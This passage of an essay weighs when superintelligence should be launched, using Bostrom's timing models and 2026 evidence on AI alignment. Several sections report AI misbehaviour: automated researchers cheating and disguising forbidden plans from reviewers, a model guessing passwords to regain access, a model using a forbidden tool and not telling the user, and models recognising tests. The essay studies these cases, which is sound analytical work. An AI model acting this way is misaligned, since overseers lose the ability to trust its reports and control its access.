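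Every success in the experiment also depended on a benchmark that could distinguish good results from bad ones. For superintelligence, researchers would have to judge whether a system was honest about plans that no human could follow, and they have no known correct answers to check against. Chen and colleagues restrict their conclusion to faults that people can already measure. They did not test whether the improvements last through extended further training on other tasks. They also warn that the harder faults may show up only after days of independent work, so each trial would take far longer than half an hour. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

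The automated researchers also sometimes cheated. The team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the AI resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the team reported came from a cheating attempt. However, the AI was not trying hard to escape detection, and a more capable and determined one might succeed in doing so.

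Automated research could also go wrong without cheating. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry that honest work could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor AIs notice. They set aside cases where an AI sabotages the research, or where it finds no solution and everyone knows it. Much of alignment research is too vague to score and hard for people to check, so the same mistake could be repeated throughout it.

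An error of this kind would distort the decision about when to stop waiting, because people can act only on their estimate of p. In the main example, people launch after 27 years, when p seems to have fallen to 2 per cent. If half of the original danger lay in errors that nobody could detect or reduce, the true p would be 16 per cent, and the chance of a good outcome would be about 80 per cent, although everyone would believe it was 93 per cent.

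### Are newer models better aligned?

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on capabilities and safety, with each new model, and its 2026 cards show alignment improving with some reversals. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures but worse than the more capable Opus and Mythos models. It also reported that Mythos 5 was roughly level with Opus 4.8 in tests of behaviour and slightly behind the older Mythos Preview. Opus 5 then scored better than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, although Anthropic did not consider it more capable overall than its strongest public model at the time. Neither a later release date nor greater capability reliably predicted better behaviour.

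The comparison for Opus 5 comes from an automated audit of about 3,200 sessions based on some 1,600 scenarios. Other Claude models played users and developers, and Mythos 5 graded the results. Opus 5 co-operated with misuse less than any other model in the audit, and it was less reckless than its predecessors. But it was slightly more likely than Mythos 5 to ignore explicit constraints, and it made up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8.

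Anthropic also monitored how its own staff used Opus 5. In fewer than 0.01 per cent of the responses it checked, the model tried to get round a safety filter or a network restriction, always to finish a task. An early version that had accidentally lost access to a service tried to log back in by guessing common passwords. A nearly final version had instructions not to fetch web pages with command-line tools. It used one anyway, after persuading itself that the rule did not apply, and didn't tell the user. Anthropic found no sign that the model was pursuing long-term plans of its own.

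A more capable model can be more dangerous even if it misbehaves less often, because it can do more harm each time. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does three times as much damage each time, the expected damage rises by half. *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic called the model the best-aligned it had released and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment risk. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi concludes that the danger is growing because capabilities are improving faster than alignment techniques.

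Anthropic partly agrees. In July it judged the overall risk from misaligned actions by its models to be very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview. When it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, it cited "increased uncertainty" after companies disclosed how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. So Anthropic did not become more confident about the overall risk during 2026, even though its audit scores improved.

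### Good behaviour and shared values

An AI may behave well in a test because it has good values, or because it has learnt what testers reward. A test helps to distinguish these only if an AI with bad values would be much more likely to fail. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an AI has values other than their own. If an AI with shared values passes 99 per cent of the time and one with other values passes 95 per cent of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to 29 per cent. If an AI with other values passed only half the time, a pass would lower it to 18 per cent. The tests in Bostrom's 2026 model are informative because he assumes that very dangerous systems often fail them, but a system that was trying to pass and knew how would not fail.

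Models can often tell when they are being tested. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* discusses Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from real use even when it did not mention the difference. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of that awareness, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly. Zvi predicted that later Opus models would get better at spotting tests and mention them less. Opus 5 did voice such suspicions less often than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Anthropic does not know why, and the model may either suspect tests less often or just mention its suspicions less often. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that test awareness seriously distorted its conclusions, partly because it built some of the tests from real work sessions.

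Researchers can also look for evidence inside the model. Anthropic examined the case in which Opus 5 fetched a web page against instructions, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into readable text. The text suggested that the model was guessing how a grader would see its action, although nobody was grading it, and that it had some awareness of being deceptive. Such inspection can reveal problems even when a model's answers look good. But the translation may be wrong, and researchers can closely inspect only a few of the millions of things a model does.

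Another limit is that Claude models carried out the audit, graded it, and reviewed a draft of the system card's alignment section. The reviewing model found shortcomings, for instance that the draft did not cover how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AIs. But models that share training methods may also share blind spots, and if they do, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges.

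Tests also cannot reproduce the situation that p is about, because no safe test gives an AI a real opportunity to take lasting control of the world. Researchers have to infer what it would do with that opportunity from how it behaves when it has less power.

A model could get perfect test results and still not share a particular person's values. Anthropic scores its models partly on how well they follow a constitution, which describes the values the company wants Claude to have. A high score means that Claude acts as Anthropic intended. Someone who disagrees with parts of the constitution, or doubts that Anthropic will keep to it, might see an AI become steadily better aligned with Anthropic's intentions and still think it almost as likely as before that AI will have values other than their own.

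### How fast does p fall?

Gan remarked that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, and the evidence from 2026 does not measure it either. One obstacle is that p is the probability of an event that would happen at most once, so nobody can count how often it occurs and check whether the rate is falling. Another is that p concerns future systems, and nobody knows how to convert a misbehaviour rate of 0.01 per cent in Opus 5 into the probability that a superintelligence takes control.

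The available measurements don't form a consistent series over time either. Anthropic has retired one benchmark for prompt injection because its models had come close to the maximum score. It also says the absolute scores in its behavioural audit are often hard to interpret and are mainly useful for comparing models. Developers replace tests that become too easy, and a model's results on the new tests cannot show how far p has fallen since the old ones were used.

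Opinion surveys have a similar weakness. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more, assuming that AI comes to outperform people at every task. That describes the level of concern at one time. Estimating a rate would require asking similar people the same question every year, and even then the surveys would measure how opinions changed rather than how the risk changed.

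The substitutes for p conflict even on its direction. In the July system card, the success rate of prompt injection fell by almost two-thirds from one Opus model to the next, which would suggest very fast progress. The same card rates the overall alignment risk higher than it was before Mythos Preview, which would suggest growing danger. The experiment with automated researchers shows that some parts of alignment research can go quickly, but those parts may account for only a small share of p.

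A person deciding what to hope for can still try several rates of decline in p. In the main example, a ten-year delay raises the chance of a good outcome from 70 to 87 per cent. If p fell by only 1 per cent of its value a year, the chance would rise to 71 per cent, and if p did not fall at all, the chance would drop to 69 per cent. Someone who found these three rates equally likely would expect the delay to add about six percentage points, nearly all of them from the possibility that progress is fast. On the impersonal view, that possibility is enough to justify hoping for the delay, unless there is a serious chance that p would rise during it because a more careless developer took the lead.

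## Could a shorter timeline leave more useful time to prepare?

If researchers learn most from the strongest AI systems, a year of work on systems close to AGI may be as useful as several years of work on weaker ones. Someone who distrusts AI could then have a reason to hope for AGI soon, because an early AGI might develop gradually and leave more time to prepare when systems are close to AGI and preparation is most useful.

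Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known version of this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023). He distinguished possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether takeoff is slow or fast. He wrote that many people at OpenAI considered "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds" the safest combination. They thought developers could coordinate more easily if AGI came soon, and they expected takeoff to be slower because less unused computing power would have piled up. A slow takeoff would give researchers time to learn by experiment how to make AI safe, and give everyone else time to adapt.

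That was OpenAI's view in 2023, and its leaders have since become more worried about speed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*, Altman told an interviewer in 2026 that takeoff would be faster than he had originally thought and that he found this stressful. In September OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, who called for "extreme caution" and feared that nobody was prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising rapidly. The essay commits OpenAI to holding back further scaling unilaterally if necessary, but says this will not be enough without broader interventions.

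OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* still presents progress as gradual, with the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It says developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* objects that this leaves OpenAI's expectations about pace unclear. The objection is fair, because progress can be continuous and still very fast. If each small step takes a week, people have little time to learn from it.

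### Why an early AGI might arrive gradually

One reason to want a slow takeoff is that developers can use each generation of models to help check and align the next, which is only a little more capable. After a sudden jump, every model they trust could be too weak to help. A slow takeoff also gives lawmakers, who tend to respond to problems they have already seen, more time to act between the first serious accidents and superintelligence.

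*Are short timelines actually bad?*, a 2023 post, tentatively agreed with Altman, but one commenter doubted that a slow takeoff would be safer. The commenter thought it would also increase the economic pressure on competitors to release unsafe models, and leaned towards a long timeline with a fast takeoff as the safest combination. Another commenter answered that a slow takeoff would bring warning shots, meaning accidents small enough to survive but serious enough to persuade companies and governments of the danger, and that these would reduce the pressure to rush.

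Altman's more contentious premise is that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon. In 2023 only a handful of companies led the field, all of them Western, and most acknowledged that AI could be catastrophic. A decade later there might be more leaders, some of them Chinese and some less careful. *Are short timelines actually bad?* argues that coordination between countries is much harder than coordination within one, so it would be better for American companies to gain experience with powerful systems before China becomes a serious competitor. Altman also thought it lucky that AGI seemed to need enormous computing power, because the world would then know who was building it. Cheaper computing could eventually make such projects easier to hide.

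Delay might also make progress less smooth. Chips get cheaper, data accumulates and model designs improve even while companies spend little on training large models. The longer companies put off heavy spending, the further AI could jump when they begin.

By this argument, a short timeline is safer only if a long one would probably lead to a faster takeoff. If takeoff would be equally slow either way, a long timeline is better, because researchers would have just as much time during takeoff and more time before it.

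Whether a shorter timeline would leave more useful time to prepare depends on what would otherwise delay AGI. A commenter on *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* imagines everyone on Earth hibernating for twenty years. AGI would arrive twenty years later, but takeoff would be just as fast. A delay speeds up takeoff only if something AI needs, such as the supply of chips, keeps growing in the meantime. Cotra's view that longer timelines go with slower takeoff therefore fits delays caused by hard technical problems, while Altman's worry about a faster takeoff fits delays in which companies hold back as chips get cheaper.

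### Trading early years for late ones

Even if hurrying now does slow takeoff, it leaves less time before takeoff, so the slower takeoff has to make up for the lost time. In the LessWrong forum's discussion of Altman's post, a commenter defended his view by quoting the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had read a draft of the post. Christiano had argued elsewhere that faster progress now leads to slower progress later, because developers use up the easy improvements sooner. If the world loses one year now and gains half a year later, the gain equals the loss when later time is worth twice as much.

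In general, if L is the early time lost, G is the late time gained, and v is the number of early years that one late year is worth, then

net gain, in early years = v × G − L

The table sets L at one year and varies the other two numbers.

| Late time gained | v = 2 | v = 5 | v = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 | +1.5 years | +4 years |
| 3 months | −0.5 | +0.25 | +1.5 |
| About 5 weeks | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0 |
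| None | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Minus 3 months | −1.5 | −2.25 | −3.5 |

The last row covers the case where hurrying makes takeoff shorter. The more valuable late time is, the more harm hurrying then does. Someone who thinks a month during takeoff is worth ten ordinary months therefore needs to be fairly sure that hurrying will lengthen takeoff, because if hurrying shortens it, they lose some of the time they value most.

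Christiano thought v could be large. He guessed that most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe, though he put the average difference lower. Even so, he did not recommend speeding up in 2023. He believed faster progress had probably stopped being beneficial around the time of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. He thought it would have been better if somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010. AI might then have reached its 2023 level by about 2018 and advanced more slowly from there, giving people more time to respond.

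A recent case suggests that researchers learn things from strong systems that they could not have learnt earlier. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult tasks for long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in new ways that the usual tests before release had missed. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learnt to build new tests.

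But v depends on the kind of work. *Are short timelines actually bad?* points out that researchers were studying the inner workings of models small enough to run on a laptop, and that many results have to build on earlier ones. For this kind of work, an early year may be worth as much as a late one. The field also needs time to grow. The post cites an estimate that the number of technical safety researchers was rising by 28 per cent a year, which would more than triple it in five years. However, some of those people joined because AGI seemed near, so the field might grow more slowly if AGI seemed far away.

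The choice between a short timeline with a slow takeoff and a long one with a fast takeoff can depend entirely on v. Suppose that p, the chance that an AI that doesn't share one's values takes control, is 30 per cent today, and that work before takeoff lowers it at a rate of 2 per cent a year. A short timeline leaves five years before takeoff and a long one leaves twenty. A slow takeoff lasts three years and a fast one lasts three months. These illustrative numbers give the following values of p at the end of takeoff.

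| Combination | p if v = 2 | p if v = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Short timeline, slow takeoff | 24% | 15% |
| Short timeline, fast takeoff | 27% | 26% |
| Long timeline, slow takeoff | 18% | 11% |
| Long timeline, fast takeoff | 20% | 19% |

A short timeline with a slow takeoff is safer than a long timeline with a fast one if a late year is worth ten early ones, but less safe if it is worth only two. They are equally safe when v is about 5.5, because the long timeline has fifteen more years before takeoff and the slow takeoff lasts two and three-quarter years longer. In both columns, p is lowest for a long timeline with a slow takeoff. State risk narrows that advantage but does not remove it here. With state risk at 0.2 per cent a year, v at 10 and a slow takeoff, the chance of a good outcome is about 85 per cent for a long timeline and 84 per cent for a short one.

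### Which overhang?

Altman's argument also relies on the claim that a short timeline leaves less of a "compute overhang". Commenters on his post disagreed about what he meant by the term, and the claim is true on some meanings and doubtful or false on others.

He may have been thinking of the price of computing. If everybody stopped working on AGI for ten years while chips kept improving, whoever then built it could run a great many copies cheaply. Waiting does increase the overhang in this sense, provided that chips keep improving.

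"Overhang" can also mean the gap between the computing power that developers use now and the most they could use. One commenter found Altman's claim puzzling because companies in early 2023 could still expand their training runs enormously, so a new algorithm that immediately led to AGI would have left them a lot of room to scale it up. In this sense, a very short timeline has a large overhang, which shrinks as companies approach the limit of what they can spend.

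The same commenter suggested that "overhang" could also mean the amount of improvement still available after somebody builds AGI. The first version would probably waste computing power, and AI researchers could then find much more efficient designs. It is far from clear that a short timeline would make this overhang smaller, though the commenter thought it obvious. If a company reached AGI early by spending more on computing instead of finding better methods, the AI would have more of those methods left to discover.

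A person who wants a smooth takeoff therefore has to say which resource they are worried about. Training larger models sooner leaves less room to increase spending later, but it doesn't stop chips from getting cheaper, and it may leave more software improvements for later. The overhang argument supports a short timeline only if the price of computing matters more than the other kinds of overhang.

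### Would hurrying slow the takeoff?

MIRI thinks that even using nearly all the world's computing power would not guarantee a gradual takeoff. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that intelligence probably has thresholds beyond which small improvements have large effects. The change from chimpanzee-like to human intelligence was gradual from one generation to the next but fast on an evolutionary scale, and other animals could not adapt to what followed.

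An AI that needed a large share of the world's computers might discover better algorithms and chips that soon allowed a thousand such AIs to run much faster. There is plenty of room for such improvements, since a modern data centre uses as much power as a small city, while a human body uses about as much as a large light bulb. Training may also need far more computing power than running the finished model. The developer could then use the same machines to run many copies as soon as training ended.

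*If Anyone Builds It* also rejects the idea that producing stronger AIs as fast as possible will teach researchers how to align them, because building more AIs does not by itself show anyone how to give them the intended goals. This objection weakens the assumption that v is always large, but it is less effective against the narrower claim that some faults appear only in strong systems, as OpenAI's experience with its long-running model shows.

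A simple mathematical model raises a different problem. In *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, the level of AI capability depends on spending on training, the efficiency of hardware and the efficiency of software:

log(capability) = log(spending) + log(hardware efficiency) + log(software efficiency)

Takeoff begins when AI capability reaches a fixed level. Developers who get there by spending more will have made less progress on hardware and software, so they leave more improvements for AI to make during takeoff. They reduce the spending overhang only by increasing the others. A smaller spending overhang is not worth a larger software overhang, because software can improve faster than companies can build chips and data centres.

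More spending also increases the number of AI researchers. If training takes the same length of time, a larger training run needs a larger computer, which can run more copies of the trained AI. In the post's model, when developers used up the available room for spending three times as fast before takeoff, the takeoff's peak speed rose from 24 to 52 factors of ten per year. When the number of AI researchers did not depend on spending, the peak speed rose only from 25.5 to 28. The post presents these speeds as illustrations, not forecasts.

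If timelines are long, however, and companies will reach the highest level of spending before takeoff anyway, spending more now does not change the peak speed, but it gives researchers longer to study capable models. Early investment therefore leaves peak takeoff speed unchanged at best, and raises it if AGI is near.

The model's writer spent 33 hours on it, warned that it could be wrong in important ways, and left out the research time that people lose when takeoff starts earlier. A commenter objected that the room for spending is not fixed and doubles every couple of years as the world produces more AI chips, so companies that expand early leave it less time to grow. This correction would restore some of Altman's case, but nobody in the discussion calculated how much.

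In the model, hoping for a short timeline is also different from trying to cause one. If AGI turns out to need only modest training runs, the timeline could be short and takeoff comparatively slow, because developers would have fewer machines on which to run copies. Learning that AGI needs only modest runs would be good news for someone who distrusts AI, but it would not follow that companies should spend more to bring AGI forward, since that would raise the number of copies. According to the model, work on efficient software might slow takeoff, and halting only this work could make takeoff faster.

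A more basic objection is that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff. A company can bring AGI forward by spending more or releasing products sooner, but takeoff speed depends largely on how the technology works. If v is 10 and p takes the values in the last table, an early AGI would need at least a 76 per cent chance of a slow takeoff to be safer than a late AGI with a 20 per cent chance. If the late AGI had a 50 per cent chance, the early one would need about 98 per cent. An early AGI must therefore be much more likely to bring a slow takeoff to make up for the fifteen lost years.

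People may still be able to influence the speed of takeoff. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that even a transition that began slowly would probably move quickly in its last stages, and that developers would probably need to slow down together at critical points. A commenter on the mathematical model noted that technical limits determine the speed only if nobody is in control, since developers who coordinated could go far slower than the technology allowed. If so, a slow takeoff comes from developers agreeing to slow down, and a short timeline helps only by making that agreement easier to reach.

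### The premises in 2026

That makes the number and nationality of the leading developers important. In 2023 a commenter on *Are short timelines actually bad?* estimated that American companies were several years ahead of China, and worried more about those companies racing one another. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1, which competed with American reasoning models only a few months old. American companies still build the strongest models, but they can no longer count on a lead of several years, so even an early AGI would arrive after China had become a serious competitor.

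Competition among American companies has not been easy to restrain either. One commenter on Altman's post thought OpenAI had greatly intensified the race by releasing ChatGPT. The release brought AGI closer but made coordination harder, and a short timeline helps coordination only if companies take the opportunity. It is harder to judge whether the leaders are still unusually cautious. OpenAI paused access to its long-running model when it found new failures, but its agents attacked Hugging Face in the same month.

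Altman's pursuit of computing power has also made it harder to rely on his argument about overhang. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* criticises his effort to raise money, as much as $7 trillion according to commenters, for a huge expansion of chip production. If abundant chips make takeoff abrupt, producing more of them should make it more abrupt. A later note on the post adds that OpenAI secured computing deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in 2025. *If Anyone Builds It* concludes that the concern about overhang was an excuse for racing ahead.

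Some commenters defended the expansion, arguing that developers learn from each increase in scale if they put new chips to work immediately, and that the danger comes from large numbers of idle chips. This has some support from Altman, who said that even all of OpenAI's planned data centres would not meet the demand for ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). But busy chips can still form an overhang, because a company with an AI capable of research could stop serving some of its customers and use those chips to run thousands of copies of the AI.

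Altman's motives do not settle whether he was right about overhang. OpenAI's chief scientist gives a simpler explanation for why the company wanted more chips: from about 2017, it believed it needed much more computing power to stay at the frontier and influence AGI. The overhang premise has weakened because, although companies have already committed vast sums and have less room to increase spending than in 2023, the world also has many more chips on which an AGI could run. Altman's point about visibility has held up better, since an 800-acre building site is hard to hide.

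The largest change is in how much AI contributes to AI research. *The Decoder* notes that OpenAI credited its coding model Codex 5.3 with helping to develop itself, and Altman suggested that the company's internal AI was speeding up its research. METR's report on Anthropic also suggests acceleration, though OpenAI's own figures show much less of it. If these are the early stages of takeoff, most of the years that Altman proposed to give up have already passed.

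Altman's premise that time with strong systems is especially valuable has held up best, but it now supports slowing down. *Are short timelines actually bad?* argued in 2023 that language models had become advanced enough for useful safety experiments, so anyone who wanted a slow takeoff should want to slow progress. It supported doing so at that point, but left open whether to stop progress for five years and did not support preventing the founding of OpenAI. The case for slowing down is stronger in 2026 because researchers have better models to study and may have less time left. A company that sped up now would probably use up the time with strong systems that Altman wanted to gain.

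## What would waiting cost people alive today?

A few decades of delay matter little on the impersonal view, but many people alive today would die before AGI could help them. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, most of them from ageing and disease. If a trustworthy superintelligence could cure those conditions, each year of waiting would mean tens of millions of deaths that it could have prevented.

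Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* works out the implications of the person-affecting view. He thinks humanity is like a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Without surgery, the patient will certainly die of the disease. The patient might do well to wait for a more skilful surgeon, but could have a fatal heart attack in any month of waiting. Bostrom rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who doesn't play is safe.

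### Now or never

The simplest version of the choice is between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Bostrom estimates that people alive today have 40 years left on average, roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that an aligned superintelligence could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. At a constant risk, life expectancy is one divided by that risk, or about 1,400 years.

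If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. This figure depends on how much life people stand to gain. If superintelligence raised the average from 40 remaining years to only 60, launching would lengthen lives only if x were below 33 per cent.

Bostrom's general condition also allows for the quality of life:

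x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If life after AGI is twice as good as life now, the break-even risk rises from 97 to 98.6 per cent in the optimistic case and from 33 to 67 per cent in the modest one.

The risk x may be lower than p, because an AI that took control with other values might let people live. Bostrom adds that the tolerable chance of misalignment could therefore be higher than 97 per cent, perhaps even 100. But this assumes that life under such an AI would be worth living. If a takeover harmed people as much as 1,400 good years would benefit them, launching would be worthwhile only if p were below about 49 per cent.

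### How long should people wait?

People may also be able to launch later, when the risk is lower. If the initial risk p₀ falls at a continuous rate r and the launch comes after T years, the average person can expect to live this many more years:

(1 − e^(−m₀T)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀T) × (1 − p₀e^(−rT)) / m₁

The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the life expectancy that follows. Bostrom finds the best date by setting the derivative to zero:

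T = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is negative, people should launch at once.

In the main example, p starts at 30 per cent and falls at 10 per cent a year. When the only risk from waiting was a state risk of 0.2 per cent a year, the best wait was about 27 years. If a yearly death rate of 1 in 40 replaces that risk, people should stop waiting when p reaches 0.025 / 0.125, or 20 per cent, which takes about 4 years. This calculation counts only the value of being alive for a successful launch and leaves out the value of life before AGI. Bostrom's formula includes those earlier years, but the best wait rises only to about 4.3 years, because a life expectancy of 40 years without AGI is so short compared with 1,400 years with it. If AGI would raise life expectancy only to 60 years, the same formula gives a best wait of 15 years.

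The two views conflict sharply over a long wait. Waiting 4 years raises an average person's chance of living to see a successful launch only from 70 to 72 per cent. Waiting 27 years raises humanity's chance of a good outcome to 93 per cent but lowers the average person's chance to about 50 per cent, because half the people alive today would be dead by then at a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year.

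The table gives Bostrom's best waits for several starting risks and rates of safety progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
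| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(For a 95 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, he prints 14.3 years, apparently by mistake, since his own formula gives 31.4.)

As on the impersonal view, people should launch early both when safety improves very slowly and when it improves very fast. But here, about 2.5 per cent of the people who could have benefited miss out with each year of waiting, so a year's wait is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by a larger proportion than that. Suppose the risk today is 50 per cent. If it falls by 1 per cent a year, waiting a year raises the chance of success from 50 to 50.5 per cent, a proportional gain of only 1 per cent, so people should launch now. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the chance of success rises to 55 per cent, a proportional gain of 10 per cent, and waiting is clearly worthwhile.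 If the risk falls by 90 per cent a year, it is down to 1 per cent after about twenty months, and there is little reason to wait longer.

The assumed death rate makes these waits too short. A constant rate of 2.5 per cent a year gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the early years. About 62 million of the world's eight billion people now die each year, which is less than 0.8 per cent. At 0.8 per cent, the best wait in the main example is about 14 years instead of 4. The right answer is probably a few years less, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. So even someone who counts only existing people may have reason to hope for a delay of about a decade.

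### Discounting, quality of life and caution

Many people care less about a benefit the further away it is. Bostrom models this with a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, at which a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as a year today. The prospect of 1,400 more years is then worth about 33 years of life now, and the prospect of 40 more is worth about 18. In the choice between launching now and never, the break-even risk falls from 97 to about 44 per cent. Discounting also makes the best wait longer in many cases. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years.

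The better life would be after AGI, the more people lose by spending another year in present conditions, and so the sooner they want it. But however good that life would be, if safety improves by 10 per cent a year, people who discount at 3 per cent should not launch immediately when the risk is above 34 per cent. Above that limit, the safety gained by waiting outweighs the chance of dying first and the discount for delay. Without discounting, the limit would be 19 per cent. Discounting therefore favours an earlier launch when life after AGI is much better than life now, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

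People also tend to be cautious with their lives. Few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom represents this caution with a standard formula from economics, in which the value of x years of life is

u(x) = x^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

The larger γ is, the faster additional years lose value. He sets it at 0.26, based on studies in health economics. At that value, a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much, and a person would risk death to double their lifespan only if the chance of success were at least 60 per cent.

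The next table adds these refinements one at a time, for a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year.

| What people take into account | 20% risk today | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Also a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also life twice as good after AGI | At once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also caution about risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

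At this rate of progress, none of these changes makes much difference to the best length of wait, but a great deal of danger remains when it ends. In the most cautious version, a risk that starts at 50 per cent is still about 21 per cent at launch. If safety improves by only 1 per cent a year, the risk at launch is 48 per cent.

### A fast approach and a short pause

So far the risk has fallen at a steady rate, but Bostrom expects a burst of progress when AGI arrives and researchers can study it directly. Progress then slows because the easiest improvements come first.

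He therefore separates the time until AGI is ready from a deliberate pause after that, before full deployment. In his examples, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for the first 3.6 months of the pause and 25 per cent for the following year. It then falls by 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and by 2 per cent a year after that. The first 1.3 years of the pause cut the risk almost in half. At 10 per cent a year, the same reduction would take about six years.

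Suppose AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10 per cent a year until then. If the calculation includes discounting, better lives after AGI and caution, the best pause is 3.6 months if the risk today is 20 per cent, 1.3 years if it is 50 per cent, and 3 years if it is 80 per cent. The best pause often ends exactly when a period of fast progress on safety ends, because another year of waiting would then add less safety for the same number of deaths.

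If people could also choose when AGI arrives, they would often do best to bring it forward. If the risk today is 20 per cent, they should build AGI at once, pause for 1.3 years and deploy it 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise could have. If it is 50 per cent, they should still build AGI at once but pause for about four years. If it is 80 per cent, they should not hurry. Bostrom advises developers to move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to slow down before deploying it ("swift to harbor, slow to berth").

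This puts numbers on the idea that time with strong systems is worth more than time before them, but Bostrom chose the rates for illustration. He also treats AGI as harmless until someone deploys it, but an AGI might do serious harm while its developer is still using it internally. OpenAI's long-running model failed in new ways at that stage.

Hurrying is also risky if the pause never happens. Suppose the risk today is 50 per cent, and a developer rushes to AGI intending to pause for four years, which would cut the risk to about 20 per cent. If a rival forces the developer to deploy at once, the risk is still 50 per cent. A slower approach would have cut it to about 30 per cent without a pause. Bostrom himself writes that the leading developers are at most a few months ahead of their competitors. Someone who doubts that companies would pause has little reason to hope that they hurry.

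The best length for a pause also depends on the death rate during it. Near-AGI systems could make the world more dangerous, for instance if they made new biological weapons easier to produce. If they doubled the death rate, the best pause in the example with an 80 per cent risk would shrink from 3 years to 1.3. If effective treatments for ageing arrived before AGI and cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400, the best pause would grow to 6.3 years.

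Medical progress without AGI could therefore greatly reduce the number of people who die while waiting. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years for AGI would then lead to about as many deaths as waiting fewer than ten years would now. He thinks systems close to AGI are unlikely to lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people. But his main tables assume that no such breakthrough happens, and he does not estimate its probability. Anyone who expects treatments for ageing without AGI should want a longer wait than those tables suggest.

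Finally, Bostrom adds the safety tests described earlier. In the example with AGI five years away, the tests delay the average launch from 1.5 to 3 years after AGI arrives and reduce the average risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 per cent. If AGI is available today, tests can instead bring the average launch forward, from 6.3 to 4.2 years, while the average risk rises slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. People are still better off overall, because launching early when the test results are good prevents deaths that a fixed delay would have caused.

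### Who gains from haste?

The best launch date for a person depends on how soon they are likely to die. In the main example, somebody with ten years left to live should want AGI launched at once, even at a 30 per cent risk, because they will probably die before it becomes much safer. Somebody with sixty years left should want to wait about eight years if their yearly risk of death is constant. A healthy twenty-year-old can wait much longer, since their actual chance of dying in the next year is less than one in a thousand.

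The people who decide when to launch AGI may have different interests from everyone else. A sixty-year-old head of an AI company who had 25 years left to live and cared only about their own lifespan would launch after eight months at a risk of about 28 per cent, far above the 2 per cent that is best for humanity's long-run future.

Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. They have less to lose if it fails and more to gain if it works, and many of them cannot wait for better odds. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest, and the younger populations of poor countries only partly make up for this.

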